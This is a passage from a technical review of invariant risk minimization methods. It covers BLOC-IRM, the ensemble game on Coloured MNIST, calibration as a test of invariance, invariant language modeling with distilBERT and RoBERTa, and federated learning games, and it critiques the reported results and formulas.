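| Game, after environment 1 moves | 0.315 | 0.25 | 0.283 |
| Game, after environment 2 moves | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Game, after 100 rounds | 6.90 | −6.43 | 0.23 |

In the game, the differences between the classifiers grow without limit, whereas the projection in BLOC-IRM removes them in every round. But the predictor gives the spurious feature about the same weight in both cases, close to the ERM value, so agreement alone has not made it more invariant.

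BLOC-IRM differs from V-IRM here because its penalty changes Φ. Suppose Φ passes on X₂ multiplied by c, with c = 1 at the start. The total loss is already at its minimum for this feature, so V-IRM's update would not change c. The gradients at the shared classifier are −1.3 and 1.3, so the penalty is 3.38 before multiplication by γ. Lowering c reduces the penalty, so BLOC-IRM begins to remove X₂ from the representation.

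This works only while the classifier does not fully compensate. If it were retrained to its optimum after every change, its coefficient would rise to 0.25/c and the predictions would stay the same, but the penalty would fall to 3.38c². Arjovsky and colleagues had prevented this by fixing the classifier, and BLOC-IRM makes it possible again. With a single small step per round, the classifier can compensate only slightly, so the method may benefit from solving its inner problem only approximately.

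### The effect of batch size

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of images used in each gradient step. Most work on Coloured MNIST had followed Arjovsky and colleagues in using the whole training set, here 50,000 images, at every step. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of 1,024 and with three techniques designed to improve large-batch training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 19 test environments.

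| Training | Ensemble game | Average of seven IRM methods |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 65.69 | 67.02 |
| Full batch, learning rate scaled to batch size | 65.82 | 67.25 |
| Full batch, learning rate adapted to each layer | 65.47 | 67.34 |
| Full batch, penalty on sharp minima | 66.23 | 67.63 |
| Small batches | 67.73 | 68.44 |

Small batches helped all seven methods, and the game gained more than any other except IRMv0. The proposed explanation is that the noisy gradients from small batches help training escape poor local minima.

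Two other differences could account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings for small batches but kept the original settings for the full batch. The small-batch runs also took roughly 9,800 steps, over 200 passes through the data, compared with 500 steps for the full-batch runs.

Ahuja and colleagues trained the game with batches of 256 in 2020, not the full batch, so the gain of two points comes from undoing a change that the comparison introduced. Zhang and colleagues describe training for a fixed length and do not mention the accuracy threshold that ended the 2020 runs. They also do not say whether their version of the game avoided the oscillation, or how.

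### Why one test environment can mislead

The usual Coloured MNIST test uses a single environment in which 90% of the colours are misleading. In the full-batch runs, the game did best in that environment, followed by Fishr (which matches the variance of gradients between environments) and then IRMv1. The order reversed when fewer than 40% of the colours were misleading.

Zhang and colleagues therefore test on 19 environments, in which the share of misleading colours rises from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. They report two measures:

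- average accuracy, the mean over the test environments;
- accuracy gap, the difference between the best and the worst of them.

The gap matters because a model that ignores colour should be equally accurate in all 19 environments. A small gap is not enough by itself, since random guessing also has a gap of zero.

On this dataset, both measures follow from *a* and *b*, the accuracies on images whose colour matches the label and on images whose colour contradicts it. If a share β of the colours is misleading, the accuracy is (1 − β)a + βb, a straight line in β. The average over the 19 environments is then (a + b)/2, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between *a* and *b*. (ERM's reported gap of 90.72 points is slightly above the maximum of 90 that this allows, presumably because of sampling error.)

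With the full batch, the game averaged 65.69% with a gap of 8.75 points. It was right on about 61% of the matching images and 71% of the contradicting ones. Like some of the 2020 models, it had learned to use colour in reverse, which raises accuracy in the standard test environment. With small batches, the average rose to 67.73% and the gap fell to 1.67 points. By the same arithmetic, accuracy in the standard test environment fell from about 69.6% to at most 68.5%, so that test alone would suggest that small batches made the game worse.

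### Results on seven datasets

Four of the datasets have an artificial spurious feature: Coloured MNIST, Coloured Fashion MNIST, Coloured Object (photographed objects with added colour) and CIFAR-MNIST (birds and planes, each paired with a digit). In CelebA, the task is to recognise smiling faces when hair colour correlates with smiling. VLCS combines photographs from four collections, and PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy gap in percentage points, from ten runs with small batches.

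| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Ensemble game | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 49.19 / 90.72 | 68.33 / 2.04 | 67.73 / 1.67 | 69.47 / 1.04 |
| Coloured Fashion MNIST | 49.77 / 88.62 | 68.76 / 1.45 | 67.49 / 1.82 | 69.43 / 1.14 |
| Coloured Object | 41.11 / 86.43 | 64.42 / 4.18 | 62.88 / 5.59 | 65.97 / 4.10 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.39 / 85.53 | 61.49 / 7.17 | 60.44 / 6.72 | 63.69 / 4.89 |
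| CelebA | 72.38 / 10.73 | 72.49 / 10.15 | 72.18 / 12.32 | 73.35 / 8.79 |
| VLCS | 63.23 / 12.39 | 62.72 / 12.74 | 62.31 / 13.37 | 63.62 / 11.55 |
| PACS | 69.95 / 14.32 | 68.93 / 14.99 | 68.12 / 15.77 | 70.31 / 14.73 |

BLOC-IRM has the highest average accuracy of all nine methods on every dataset, and the smallest gap on four of the seven. The game has the lowest average accuracy of the IRM methods on five datasets and the second lowest on the other two. On CelebA, VLCS and PACS, the game is less accurate than ERM and has a larger gap.

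The last two rows are weaker evidence about invariance. Three of the four test environments in VLCS and PACS are also training environments, though the test images are new. The gap in these rows also reflects how hard the environments are, since sketches may be harder to classify than photographs even for a model that uses only stable features. BLOC-IRM leads ERM by less than half a point on these datasets.

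Zhang and colleagues also replaced BLOC-IRM's penalty while keeping the forced agreement. On Coloured MNIST, average accuracy fell from 69.47% to 67.14% with the IRMv1 penalty, 63.25% with the Fishr penalty and 62.71% with a penalty on differences between the environments' losses. All three scored below the game, which doesn't force agreement. IRMv0, which has the gradient penalty but no auxiliary classifiers, reached 68.37%. The choice of penalty therefore matters much more on this task than forcing agreement, which seems to add about one percentage point.

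The game was also more sensitive to the training data. When colour was misleading in 10% and 15% of the images in the two training environments, instead of 10% and 20%, its accuracy fell to 66.39% and its gap rose to 4.47. Adding a third training environment did not help. When digits, classes or colours were unevenly represented in training, the game lost between five and six points, more than any other IRM method, while BLOC-IRM lost between two and just over three.

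BLOC-IRM also improved on IRMv1 in the two-bit failure case of Kamath and colleagues, where the digit gives the correct label 90% of the time. It averaged 84.22%, compared with 83.09% for ERM and 76.89% for IRMv1. But the shared predictor was still not invariant. Its gap was 11 points, whereas a predictor that used only the digit would have scored 90% with no gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over ERM is small. They describe the main contribution as replacing the game's ensemble, which they think "deviates from the spirit" of IRM.

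### A less favourable retest

BLOC-IRM did worse in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Kotaro Yoshida and Konstantinos Slavakis, 2025). They used a larger network on the coloured images and tested each method on one held-out environment per dataset. The figures are percentage test accuracies over three runs.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
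|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 64.2 |

BLOC-IRM beat IRMv1 only on Coloured MNIST. Full-batch training may have hurt its performance on the coloured images, but not on PACS and VLCS, where the batches contained 32 images. These results are hard to compare directly with the earlier ones because they use one test environment, but they do not support a general advantage for BLOC-IRM.

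Yoshida and Slavakis also identify a weakness of gradient penalties, which is that a low training loss makes the penalty small, whichever features produced that loss. Suppose an environment's loss is never negative, its current value is at most δ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most L. If the slope is g, a gradient descent step with step size 1/L lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L). The loss cannot fall below zero, so g² is at most 2Lδ. They prove this for IRMv1's single multiplier, but the same argument covers the larger gradient in BLOC-IRM. A large network that memorises its training labels can therefore keep the penalty small while relying on spurious features.

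Their remedy penalises the gradient more heavily in the environments where it is large, or penalises its variation between environments. This raised BLOC-IRM's average to between 65.5% and 65.7%, still below that of plain IRMv1. Other recent work avoids choosing between an ensemble and a consensus. Grunenwald and colleagues, for instance, train one shared classifier with the IRMv1 penalty from the start.

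### Calibration as a test of invariance

IRM requires the right probabilities in every environment, which accuracy does not measure. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the label applies to 90% of the cases given a probability of 90%. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers patients to whom a model gives a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on something that differs between the hospitals.

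For yes-or-no labels, calibration across environments is closely connected with invariance. If a classifier is calibrated in every training environment, a given score corresponds to the same frequency of positive labels in all of them, so the classifier's output is invariant. Conversely, if each score corresponds to the same frequency in every environment, replacing the score with that frequency makes the classifier calibrated everywhere without increasing its mean squared error. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) relates calibration in every environment to well-calibration, a criterion from research on fairness.

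Calibration, like invariance, does not imply accuracy, since a constant prediction can be calibrated. It also cannot make up for too few training environments. In the linear Gaussian model of Wald and colleagues, a calibrated classifier is guaranteed to ignore all spurious features only if there are more than twice as many training environments as spurious features and the environments differ sufficiently.

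Calibration is a simple way to check whether training has reached an equilibrium of the ensemble game. Suppose the ensemble gives a group of images a 90% probability of having a label, but only 85% of them have it in environment e. With unrestricted classifiers and cross-entropy loss, changing e's classifier to bring the probability down to 85% would lower the loss in e, so the ensemble is not at an equilibrium. The same holds for miscalibration in any other training environment, but passing the check in all of them does not prove that training has reached an equilibrium.

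In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Kotaro Yoshida and Hiroki Naganuma compare IRM variants, including the game, by a weaker standard. They group predictions by confidence and average the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error. They then check whether this error is similar across environments. By this standard, a model that is overconfident by ten points in every environment is still invariant. Such a model could not come from an equilibrium of the game, however, because every environment could reduce its loss by correcting the overconfidence.

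This measure can also miss a failure of invariance because it ignores the direction of the error. On Coloured MNIST, a model that assigns 85% probability to the label matching the colour is overconfident by five points in one training environment and underconfident by five in the other. Its calibration error is five points in both, although it relies entirely on colour. Including the test environment exposes the failure, because the error there is 75 points. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this problem by assuming that models are overconfident, as modern networks often are.

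Yoshida and Naganuma trained each method on Coloured MNIST with many settings and compared its calibration error in training and at test. IRMv1 and three of its variants had similar errors in training and at test. The game, like ERM, was often much more overconfident at test. Some runs of the game had similar errors in both, but those errors were large, and the results varied widely. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the separate classifiers overfit their own environments. Oscillations during training could have the same effect, since the ensemble's reliance on colour depends on when the run stops.

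The game did better on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, three datasets where colour was not the issue. To make the comparison fair, Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training when the methods had similar average test accuracies, between 75.0% and 78.1%. The table gives the variance of the calibration error across environments. Lower variance means the error is more consistent.

| Method | Rotated digits | PACS | VLCS | Average |
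|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 |
| IRMv1 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 |
| IRMv1 with information bottleneck | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 |
| Ensemble game | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.22 |

The game is very slightly ahead on these averages, although Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that the bottleneck method is the most consistent. The bottleneck method leads on their two other calibration measures, also by small margins. With only three runs per method and large differences between runs, we can't tell from these results which of the two is better. The standard deviation printed for the game's average, 27.59, is exactly the sum of its three entries and is probably a misprint.

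These datasets are also an easier test for the game than Coloured MNIST. A rotated 7 is still a 7, and a sketch of a dog is still a dog, so the environments differ mainly in which images they contain and much less in the correct label for a given image. One classifier can therefore be close to optimal in all of them without discarding any feature. That is not possible on Coloured MNIST, because the relationship between colour and label changes across environments.

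## Language models with one output layer per environment

Text comes from many sources, such as encyclopaedias, news sites and social media, and some word associations hold in only a few of them. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) adapted V-IRM, the ensemble game with a learned representation, to language models that fill in missing words. To test whether the benefit comes from averaging or from training in turns, they compared it with a plain ensemble that averages its outputs in the same way but does not train in turns.

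The motivating example is the sentence "___ is the best doctor". Existing models score "he" much higher than "she", although nothing in the sentence indicates gender. If this association is missing from one training environment, it is not invariant, and the model should drop it. In "___ is the best doctor, she is great!", the later "she" makes "she" the better guess for the blank in every environment, so the model should keep that association.

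### A shared body and several output layers

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the visible ones. Its body, a transformer network, turns the visible words into features, and an output layer then gives every entry in the vocabulary a score (or logit). The body is the representation Φ, and the output layer is the classifier.

Peyrard and colleagues start from one of two small pretrained models, distilBERT or RoBERTa, and give each of the n environments its own copy of the output layer. The prediction for a text x uses the average of their scores:

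> softmax( [w₁(Φ(x)) + … + wₙ(Φ(x))] / n )

Each turn of training then has three steps.

1. Draw a batch of text from environment e.
2. Compute the loss of the ensemble predictor on that batch.
3. Take one gradient step on wₑ and on Φ to lower this loss, while the other output layers stand still.

The same process then repeats for the next environment. Training ends after a fixed number of steps, whereas the 2020 image runs ended at an accuracy threshold.

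### The body changes at every turn

In Theorem 1's game, Φ stays fixed while the environments choose their classifiers. V-IRM updates Φ separately, to lower the total loss. Here each environment also updates the body, to lower its own loss. Peyrard and colleagues chose this because they found it more stable than updating the body periodically.

They argue that giving each output layer the same number of updates makes the game converge to a classifier that is optimal in every environment, and they credit Ahuja and colleagues with showing this. But Theorem 1 does not establish that training reaches an equilibrium, and it does not depend on the number of updates.

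The new rule also changes where training can settle. It can settle only where no environment can lower its loss by a small change to its output layer or to the body. An invariant predictor that discards a spurious feature usually does not meet this condition, because an environment can lower its loss by changing the body to include the feature again.

In the two-feature regression example, Φ multiplies X₂ by c, and the average classifier gives X₂ the weight b. V-IRM moves away from the right representation (c = 0) unless b is zero, and the same happens here. If b is positive, the first environment's turn raises c in proportion to 1.8b and the second's lowers it in proportion to only 0.8b, so c rises overall.

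### Clean text after training with HTML

The first experiment used 120,000 Wikipedia articles, half as clean text and half as full HTML pages. Peyrard and colleagues trained each model further on both environments and measured its perplexity on 25,000 held-out sentences of clean text. Perplexity, where lower is better, is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words.

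They compared the game with three other methods:

- ordinary training, with one output layer and the pooled data;
- a multi-task model, with one output layer per environment, each trained as a separate task;
- a plain ensemble, with the same averaged output as the game, but in which every batch updates every output layer.

The table gives the average perplexity over 16 combinations of settings, with 95% confidence intervals for the trained models.

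| Method | distilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14.43 | 6.71 |
| Ordinary training | 4.71 ± 0.05 | 3.93 ± 0.06 |
| Multi-task | 4.65 ± 0.05 | 3.74 ± 0.05 |
| Plain ensemble | 4.66 ± 0.03 | 3.79 ± 0.02 |
| Game | 4.43 ± 0.03 | 3.66 ± 0.04 |

Most of the improvement comes from continuing the training. The game improves on ordinary training by a further 0.28 points with distilBERT and 0.27 with RoBERTa. The plain ensemble improves on ordinary training by 0.05 and 0.14 points, so the remaining 0.23 and 0.13 come from whatever distinguishes the game from the plain ensemble.

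Settings such as the learning rate strongly affect perplexity, so Peyrard and colleagues also compared the methods with matched settings. The estimated probability that the game does better is 0.98 against ordinary training, 0.92 against the multi-task model and 0.89 against the plain ensemble. The game's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and averaging outputs does not by itself explain it.

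HTML pages contain more lines than clean articles, so training on the pooled articles uses more HTML than clean text. Alternating between the two environments gives clean text half of all batches, which could by itself explain a better score on clean text. In an earlier version of the experiment, Peyrard and colleagues repeated the comparison between the game and ordinary training with equal numbers of lines and got largely the same result.

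### Turns and step size

The plain ensemble is a weaker test of averaging than it looks. In the game, all output layers start with the same pretrained weights. If the plain ensemble's layers do too, they get the same gradient from every batch and stay identical throughout training. Averaging them then has no effect, and the ensemble is equivalent to a model with a single output layer. Its small lead over ordinary training would then have to come from something other than averaging, such as the order of the batches.

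The comparison with the game also involves a difference in step size. Suppose the output layers are linear and training uses plain gradient steps of size η. Each layer contributes 1/n of the average, so its gradient is 1/n of the gradient g for the average layer. In one turn, the average then moves as follows:

> plain ensemble: all n layers move by ηg/n, so the average moves by ηg/n
>
> game: one layer moves by ηg/n, so the average moves by ηg/n²

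The body's gradient depends only on the average of the output layers. The game therefore updates the body and this average exactly as if they were a model with a single output layer, trained on the environments in turn with a step size of η/n² for that layer. The separate layers affect the predictions only through their average.

For example, in the earlier two-feature calculation with a step size of 0.1, the game moved the average spurious coefficient from 0.25 to 0.283 and then to 0.248. A single coefficient trained on the two environments in turn with a step size of 0.025 takes the same values.

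This equivalence is not exact for real language models, because the standard output layers of distilBERT and RoBERTa include a nonlinear step, and an optimiser such as Adam rescales each layer's gradients using that layer's past gradients. Even with Adam, the average moves roughly n times as far per batch in the plain ensemble as in the game, because each batch updates n layers instead of one.

Comparing the methods at the same nominal learning rate therefore does not isolate the effect of taking turns. With two environments, a fairer control would be a plain ensemble with half the learning rate for its output layers. A smaller step could help by preserving more of the pretrained output layer during the HTML batches, or hurt by slowing learning. Without this control, the results show that the game's complete training procedure has an advantage, but not that competition between environments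 causes it.

### When the text reveals its environment

The test sentences in the HTML experiment come from the same source as the clean training text, so the experiment does not test the model in a new environment. The two environments also conflict little. HTML is easy to recognise, so a sufficiently flexible model can predict tags in HTML pages and ordinary words in clean articles. One classifier could then be optimal in both environments without the model discarding any information.

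*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of causal methods, distinguishes two kinds of shift between environments. In a correlation shift, the relation between features and labels changes. In a diversity shift, the environments differ in style, as sketches and photographs of horses do. The shift between HTML and clean text is mainly a diversity shift.

A more extreme test used English and Farsi Wikipedia articles as the two environments. The perplexity of a multilingual version of RoBERTa fell from 14.56 to 6.44 on a mixture of both languages, even though they share no vocabulary, which might have led the game to discard every word association as unstable. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the body learns to recognise the language and treat each one separately.

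The result is evidence that the game does not destroy useful associations, as the paper claims. But it also shows how a model can nearly satisfy the invariance condition without finding anything the environments have in common. In the earlier study of clinical notes from two sources, a representation that revealed the source could satisfy the constraint in the same way.

### Gendered terms

In the second experiment, the two environments have opposite gender associations. Peyrard and colleagues left part of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, unchanged and swapped gendered terms such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen" in the rest. If "doctor" makes "he" more likely in the unchanged text, it makes "she" more likely in the swapped text.

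They measured bias by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the female and male terms of a pair, s_f and s_m:

> bias = 1 − H₂( s_f / (s_f + s_m) )

H₂ is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two options. The bias is 0 if both terms are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one of them. Before this training, the average bias was 0.39 for distilBERT and 0.46 for RoBERTa. A bias of 0.39 corresponds to probabilities of about 85% for one term and 15% for the other.

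When the swapped environment was a quarter the size of the original one, the game reduced the bias and ordinary training did not. With matched settings, the estimated probability that the game had the lower bias was above 0.96. When the two environments were the same size, both methods reduced the bias by about the same amount. In a later run over a range of sizes, the game kept its advantage while the swapped environment was less than 80% the size of the original, and lost it above that. The plain ensemble and the multi-task model scored between the game and ordinary training.

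The size of the environments may matter because the game gives each environment the same number of turns, however much text it contains, whereas ordinary training gives the larger environment more weight. Suppose "he" has a probability of 85% in some context in the original text and 15% in the swapped text. The table shows the best single prediction for the pooled data.

| Size of swapped environment relative to original | Probability of "he" in pooled data | Bias |
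|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 54% | less than 0.01 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

A method that weights the environments equally would predict 50% whatever the size of the swapped environment. It would have a clear advantage when that environment is small and almost none at 80%, as in the experiment. Ordinary training with equal numbers of batches from each environment might therefore do as well as the game. If the plain ensemble also drew its batches in equal turns, its intermediate score is evidence against this, because equal weighting should have reduced its bias to the game's level.

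A bias of zero also does not indicate an equilibrium. If the model gives "he" 50%, the loss in the first environment would fall if the prediction moved towards 85%, and the loss in the second would fall if it moved towards 15%. The prediction is optimal in neither environment, like the average spurious coefficient of 0.25 in the two-feature example. It may still be the fairest prediction, but a prediction can be fair between the terms without being invariant.

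Removing the association with "doctor" from the representation might not solve this. If "he" is more common than "she" in the original text overall, then "she" is more common in the swapped text. With no other evidence about gender, the best guess still differs between the environments, so no single classifier is optimal in both.

Perplexity barely differed between the two methods. In the runs with a small swapped environment, it was 5.82 for both with distilBERT, and 4.16 for the game and 4.14 for ordinary training with RoBERTa. Reducing the bias therefore did not make the models worse at predicting words in general. Because gendered terms are a small share of all words, a model can change how it uses a spurious association while its perplexity stays the same.

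### Unseen domains

Only the third experiment tests on a source left out of training. It uses the Pile, a collection of text from varied domains, including scientific papers, film subtitles and computer code. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 3, 9 or 13 of these domains and tested on another. The table gives average perplexities for eight test domains.

| Test domain | Game | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
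| arXiv papers | 5.71 | 5.93 |
| OpenWebText | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 4.42 | 4.44 |
| US patents | 4.14 | 4.19 |
| PubMed abstracts | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| PubMed Central articles | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| GitHub | 5.84 | 5.93 |
| YouTube subtitles | 4.78 | 4.76 |

The game does better on seven of the eight domains, but it reduces perplexity by only 1.3% on average, and Peyrard and colleagues note that the difference is not always statistically significant. In comparisons with matched settings, the game's advantage grew with more training steps and more training domains. More domains should help an invariant method because they rule out more spurious features, but they may also help for other reasons.

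These domains were new only to this stage of training, since RoBERTa's original training data included OpenWebText, for example. The experiment does not identify any feature whose relation to the missing word changes between domains, so a lower perplexity cannot show that the model stopped using one. Peyrard and colleagues also saw smaller gains on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, after training on the Pile. They conclude that the Pile's domains may not be the right environments for those tasks, and leave the choice of environments to future work.

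### Output layers that drift apart

To examine the output layers, Peyrard and colleagues split emails from the company Enron into two environments and PubMed abstracts into two more. They trained RoBERTa on all four for 5,000 steps and repeated this ten times. The four output layers moved apart during training, but layers for the same kind of text stayed much closer together than layers for different kinds.

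This confirms that each layer retains information about its own environment, although no layer ever makes a prediction alone. The result is also expected given the update rule, because each layer accumulates the gradients of one environment, and two samples of emails produce similar gradients.

The layers can differ at an equilibrium, since only their average matters there, but they should not keep drifting. At an equilibrium, the average gradient for each layer on its own environment's data is zero, so the only remaining movement should be noise from individual batches. The continued drift may mean only that 5,000 steps were too few, but it gives no evidence that training had reached an equilibrium.

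Neither perplexity on held-out text nor the bias score measures whether the shared predictor is the best available in each training environment. Fitting a new classifier to each environment on the frozen representation, as described for the image experiments, would test this directly. But even if the ensemble passed, it might have done so by recognising the source of each text.

### Larger language models

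A limited literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a larger language model with one output layer per environment in this way. Peyrard's published code, *invariant language models*, supports only RoBERTa and distilBERT. C4DT, a digital-trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, lists the project as inactive in its catalogue entry *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021).

Peyrard and colleagues say that the method adds little overhead because it repeats only the output layers for each environment, and these are small compared with the body of the model. In the base version of RoBERTa, however, the matrix that turns 768 features into scores for about 50,000 vocabulary entries has about 39 million weights, nearly a third of the model's total. The overhead is small only if the environments share this matrix, since each additional environment would otherwise need its own copy.

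Some larger models also have separate components for different kinds of text, but not to find invariant predictors. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave each domain its own expert layers in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Users can mix, add or remove these experts after training. Each expert specialises in one domain, so it can exploit associations that hold only there, which an invariant predictor should ignore.

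## Federated learning with one classifier per client

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records. The data stay with the participants, called clients, and a server coordinates training by exchanging model updates with them. Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, so a mammogram can contain patterns that correlate with cancer at only one hospital. In *FL Games*, Sharut Gupta, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues use this example to argue that each client can be an environment in the ensemble game from Ahuja's 2020 paper.

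In the standard method, federated averaging, each client trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights, usually in proportion to how much data each client has. Like ERM, this method is designed to achieve a low average loss, so a spurious feature that helps most clients keeps its weight in the averaged model.

### What each client trains and sends

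With a learned representation, training alternates between two kinds of round.

1. In a representation round, each client computes how a change in Φ would affect the ensemble's loss on its own data and sends this gradient to the server. The server averages the gradients, weighted by amount of data, and takes one step on Φ.
2. In a classifier round, each client takes one gradient step on its own classifier, on a batch of 256 images, to lower the ensemble's loss. It then sends the new classifier to all the other clients.

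The ensemble predictor is the plain average of the classifiers' outputs. If Φ is fixed to the identity, only the classifier rounds remain.

Each client keeps its data local but shares a network trained on it, and Gupta and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee. Communication also grows with the number of clients. With ten clients, each must receive nine networks per classifier round, compared with one in federated averaging.

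### The remedy for oscillation

To damp the oscillations seen in 2020, which arise when clients pull a spurious weight in opposite directions, each client stores the others' recent classifiers. The experiments used a memory of five. The text and the formula in *FL Games* disagree about how a client uses this memory. Let N be the number of clients, Sₖ the sum of the other clients' current classifiers, and Mₖ the sum of their averages over the stored rounds. Client k then chooses wₖ to minimise one of the following:

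> according to the text:  Rᵏ( ((wₖ + Mₖ)/N) ∘ Φ )
>
> according to the formula:  Rᵏ( ((wₖ + Sₖ + Mₖ)/N) ∘ Φ )

The formula counts the other clients twice, once in the present and once in the past, but still divides by N.

The two-feature regression example shows the effect. The best coefficient of the spurious feature is 0.9 for client 1 and −0.4 for client 2. Both clients start with a coefficient of 0.25 and take turns making full best responses. The table gives the average coefficient after each move.

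| Move | Original game | Past choices only (text) | Past and current choices (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Client 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Client 2 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.79 |
| Client 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.56 |
| Client 2 | −0.40 | 0.14 | −1.66 |
| Client 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.89 |
| Client 2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −3.23 |

If clients respond only to past choices, the oscillation shrinks but does not disappear. With a full memory of five, the average eventually alternates between 0.38 and 0.12, a fifth of the original swing. If both clients move at the same time, the average converges to 0.25, the coefficient that ERM finds, which is optimal for neither client. The two classifiers keep moving apart, so the game has not reached an equilibrium even though the ensemble looks stable.

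Theorem 1 would apply if the individual classifiers, and not only the ensemble, stopped changing. The average of each client's past classifiers would then equal its current one, and the result would be an equilibrium of the original game.

Under the printed formula, full best responses make the oscillation grow. The formula also gives the wrong answer for a stable feature. If the feature's best coefficient is 1 for every client, the average coefficient at the only resting point is 2/3 with two clients and 0.53 with ten. In classification, scaling down every score makes the model underconfident but leaves its predicted labels unchanged, so accuracy would not reveal the error. The experiments used single gradient steps, which are much smaller than full best responses, so the published curves do not show which rule the code followed.

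Fictitious play is an old idea in game theory in which players respond to their opponents' history. *Fictitious GAN* (2018) applies it to two competing neural networks and cites a proof that fictitious play converges in continuous zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The ensemble game is not zero-sum, because all clients gain from a better coefficient on a stable feature. Gupta and colleagues leave the theory of their smoothed version to future work.

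### Simultaneous turns

In the original game, the last client has to wait for all the others to move. Gupta and colleagues let all clients move at the same time, so a full cycle takes one classifier round however many clients there are.

This changes the game's behaviour. Suppose the classifiers are linear, Φ is fixed, and each client takes one plain gradient step of size η. Client k's gradient is 1/N of the gradient gₖ for the average classifier, so the average moves by

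> −(η/N) · (g₁ + … + g_N)/N

which is exactly a step of ERM with equal weight for each client. In this simple case, therefore, the simultaneous game has no pressure towards invariance at all. Any difference from ERM in the experiments has to come from the nonlinear networks, the Adam optimiser, the memory or the stopping rule.

Large simultaneous steps cause a different problem: the coefficient of a stable feature can oscillate. Suppose the best coefficient is 1 for both of two clients, and both start at 0. Each client moves to 2, expecting to bring the average to 1, but together they bring it to 2. Both then return to 0, and the cycle repeats. With ten clients, the error grows ninefold each round. If the clients took turns, the first move would bring the average to 1. Oscillation is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is spurious when clients update simultaneously.

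### Faster learning of the representation

V-IRM updates Φ using one small batch, which makes it slow. In the fast version, each client computes its gradient for Φ over all its data. Gupta and colleagues attribute the speed-up to larger steps towards the optimum. Lower gradient noise is a more likely reason, since the Adam optimiser they use largely cancels differences in gradient size. The update still moves Φ in the direction ERM would, only more accurately.

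### Accuracy

The main experiments have two training clients and one test client. Three of the four datasets come from the 2020 paper or follow it closely. In the fourth, Spurious CIFAR10, the task is to classify photographs as vehicles or animals, and the spurious feature is a small black patch in the top left or top right corner. The label noise and the shares of misleading images are the same as in the 2020 paper.

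The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs, from the workshop version of the paper. The last column estimates accuracy on Coloured MNIST images whose colour matches the label, then on those whose colour contradicts it, using the same calculation as for the 2020 results. The calculation does not apply to FedBN, a variant of federated averaging with local normalisation layers, because it had memorised nearly all its training labels.

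| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 | Coloured Desprites | Coloured MNIST, match / contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 12.5 ± 4.3 | 13.3 ± 2.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 22.6 ± 2.3 | 99 / 3 |
| FedBN | 47.2 ± 3.8 | 41.2 ± 1.9 | 25.2 ± 4.1 | 25.2 ± 1.8 | – |
| Fixed Φ, in turn | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 45.4 ± 4.3 | 52.9 ± 4.4 | 54 / 68 |
| Fixed Φ, in turn, memory | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 71.8 ± 1.6 | 45.5 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 7.1 | 62 / 67 |
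| Fixed Φ, simultaneous | 67.1 ± 3.0 | 69.7 ± 2.1 | 52.1 ± 1.6 | 56.5 ± 6.2 | 56 / 68 |
| Fixed Φ, simultaneous, memory | 67.2 ± 3.0 | 71.4 ± 4.2 | 54.7 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.0 | 60 / 68 |
| Learned Φ, in turn | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 1.3 | 46.1 ± 6.0 | 62.8 ± 7.2 | 55 / 65 |
| Learned Φ, in turn, memory, fast | 65.8 ± 3.3 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 50.9 ± 3.3 | 68.2 ± 4.6 | 60 / 66 |
| Learned Φ, simultaneous | 68.3 ± 5.2 | 69.9 ± 3.4 | 50.4 ± 3.0 | 65.9 ± 6.8 | 50 / 70 |
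| Learned Φ, simultaneous, memory, fast | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 69.4 ± 5.5 | 49.9 ± 5.7 | 68.9 ± 6.5 | 63 / 66 |

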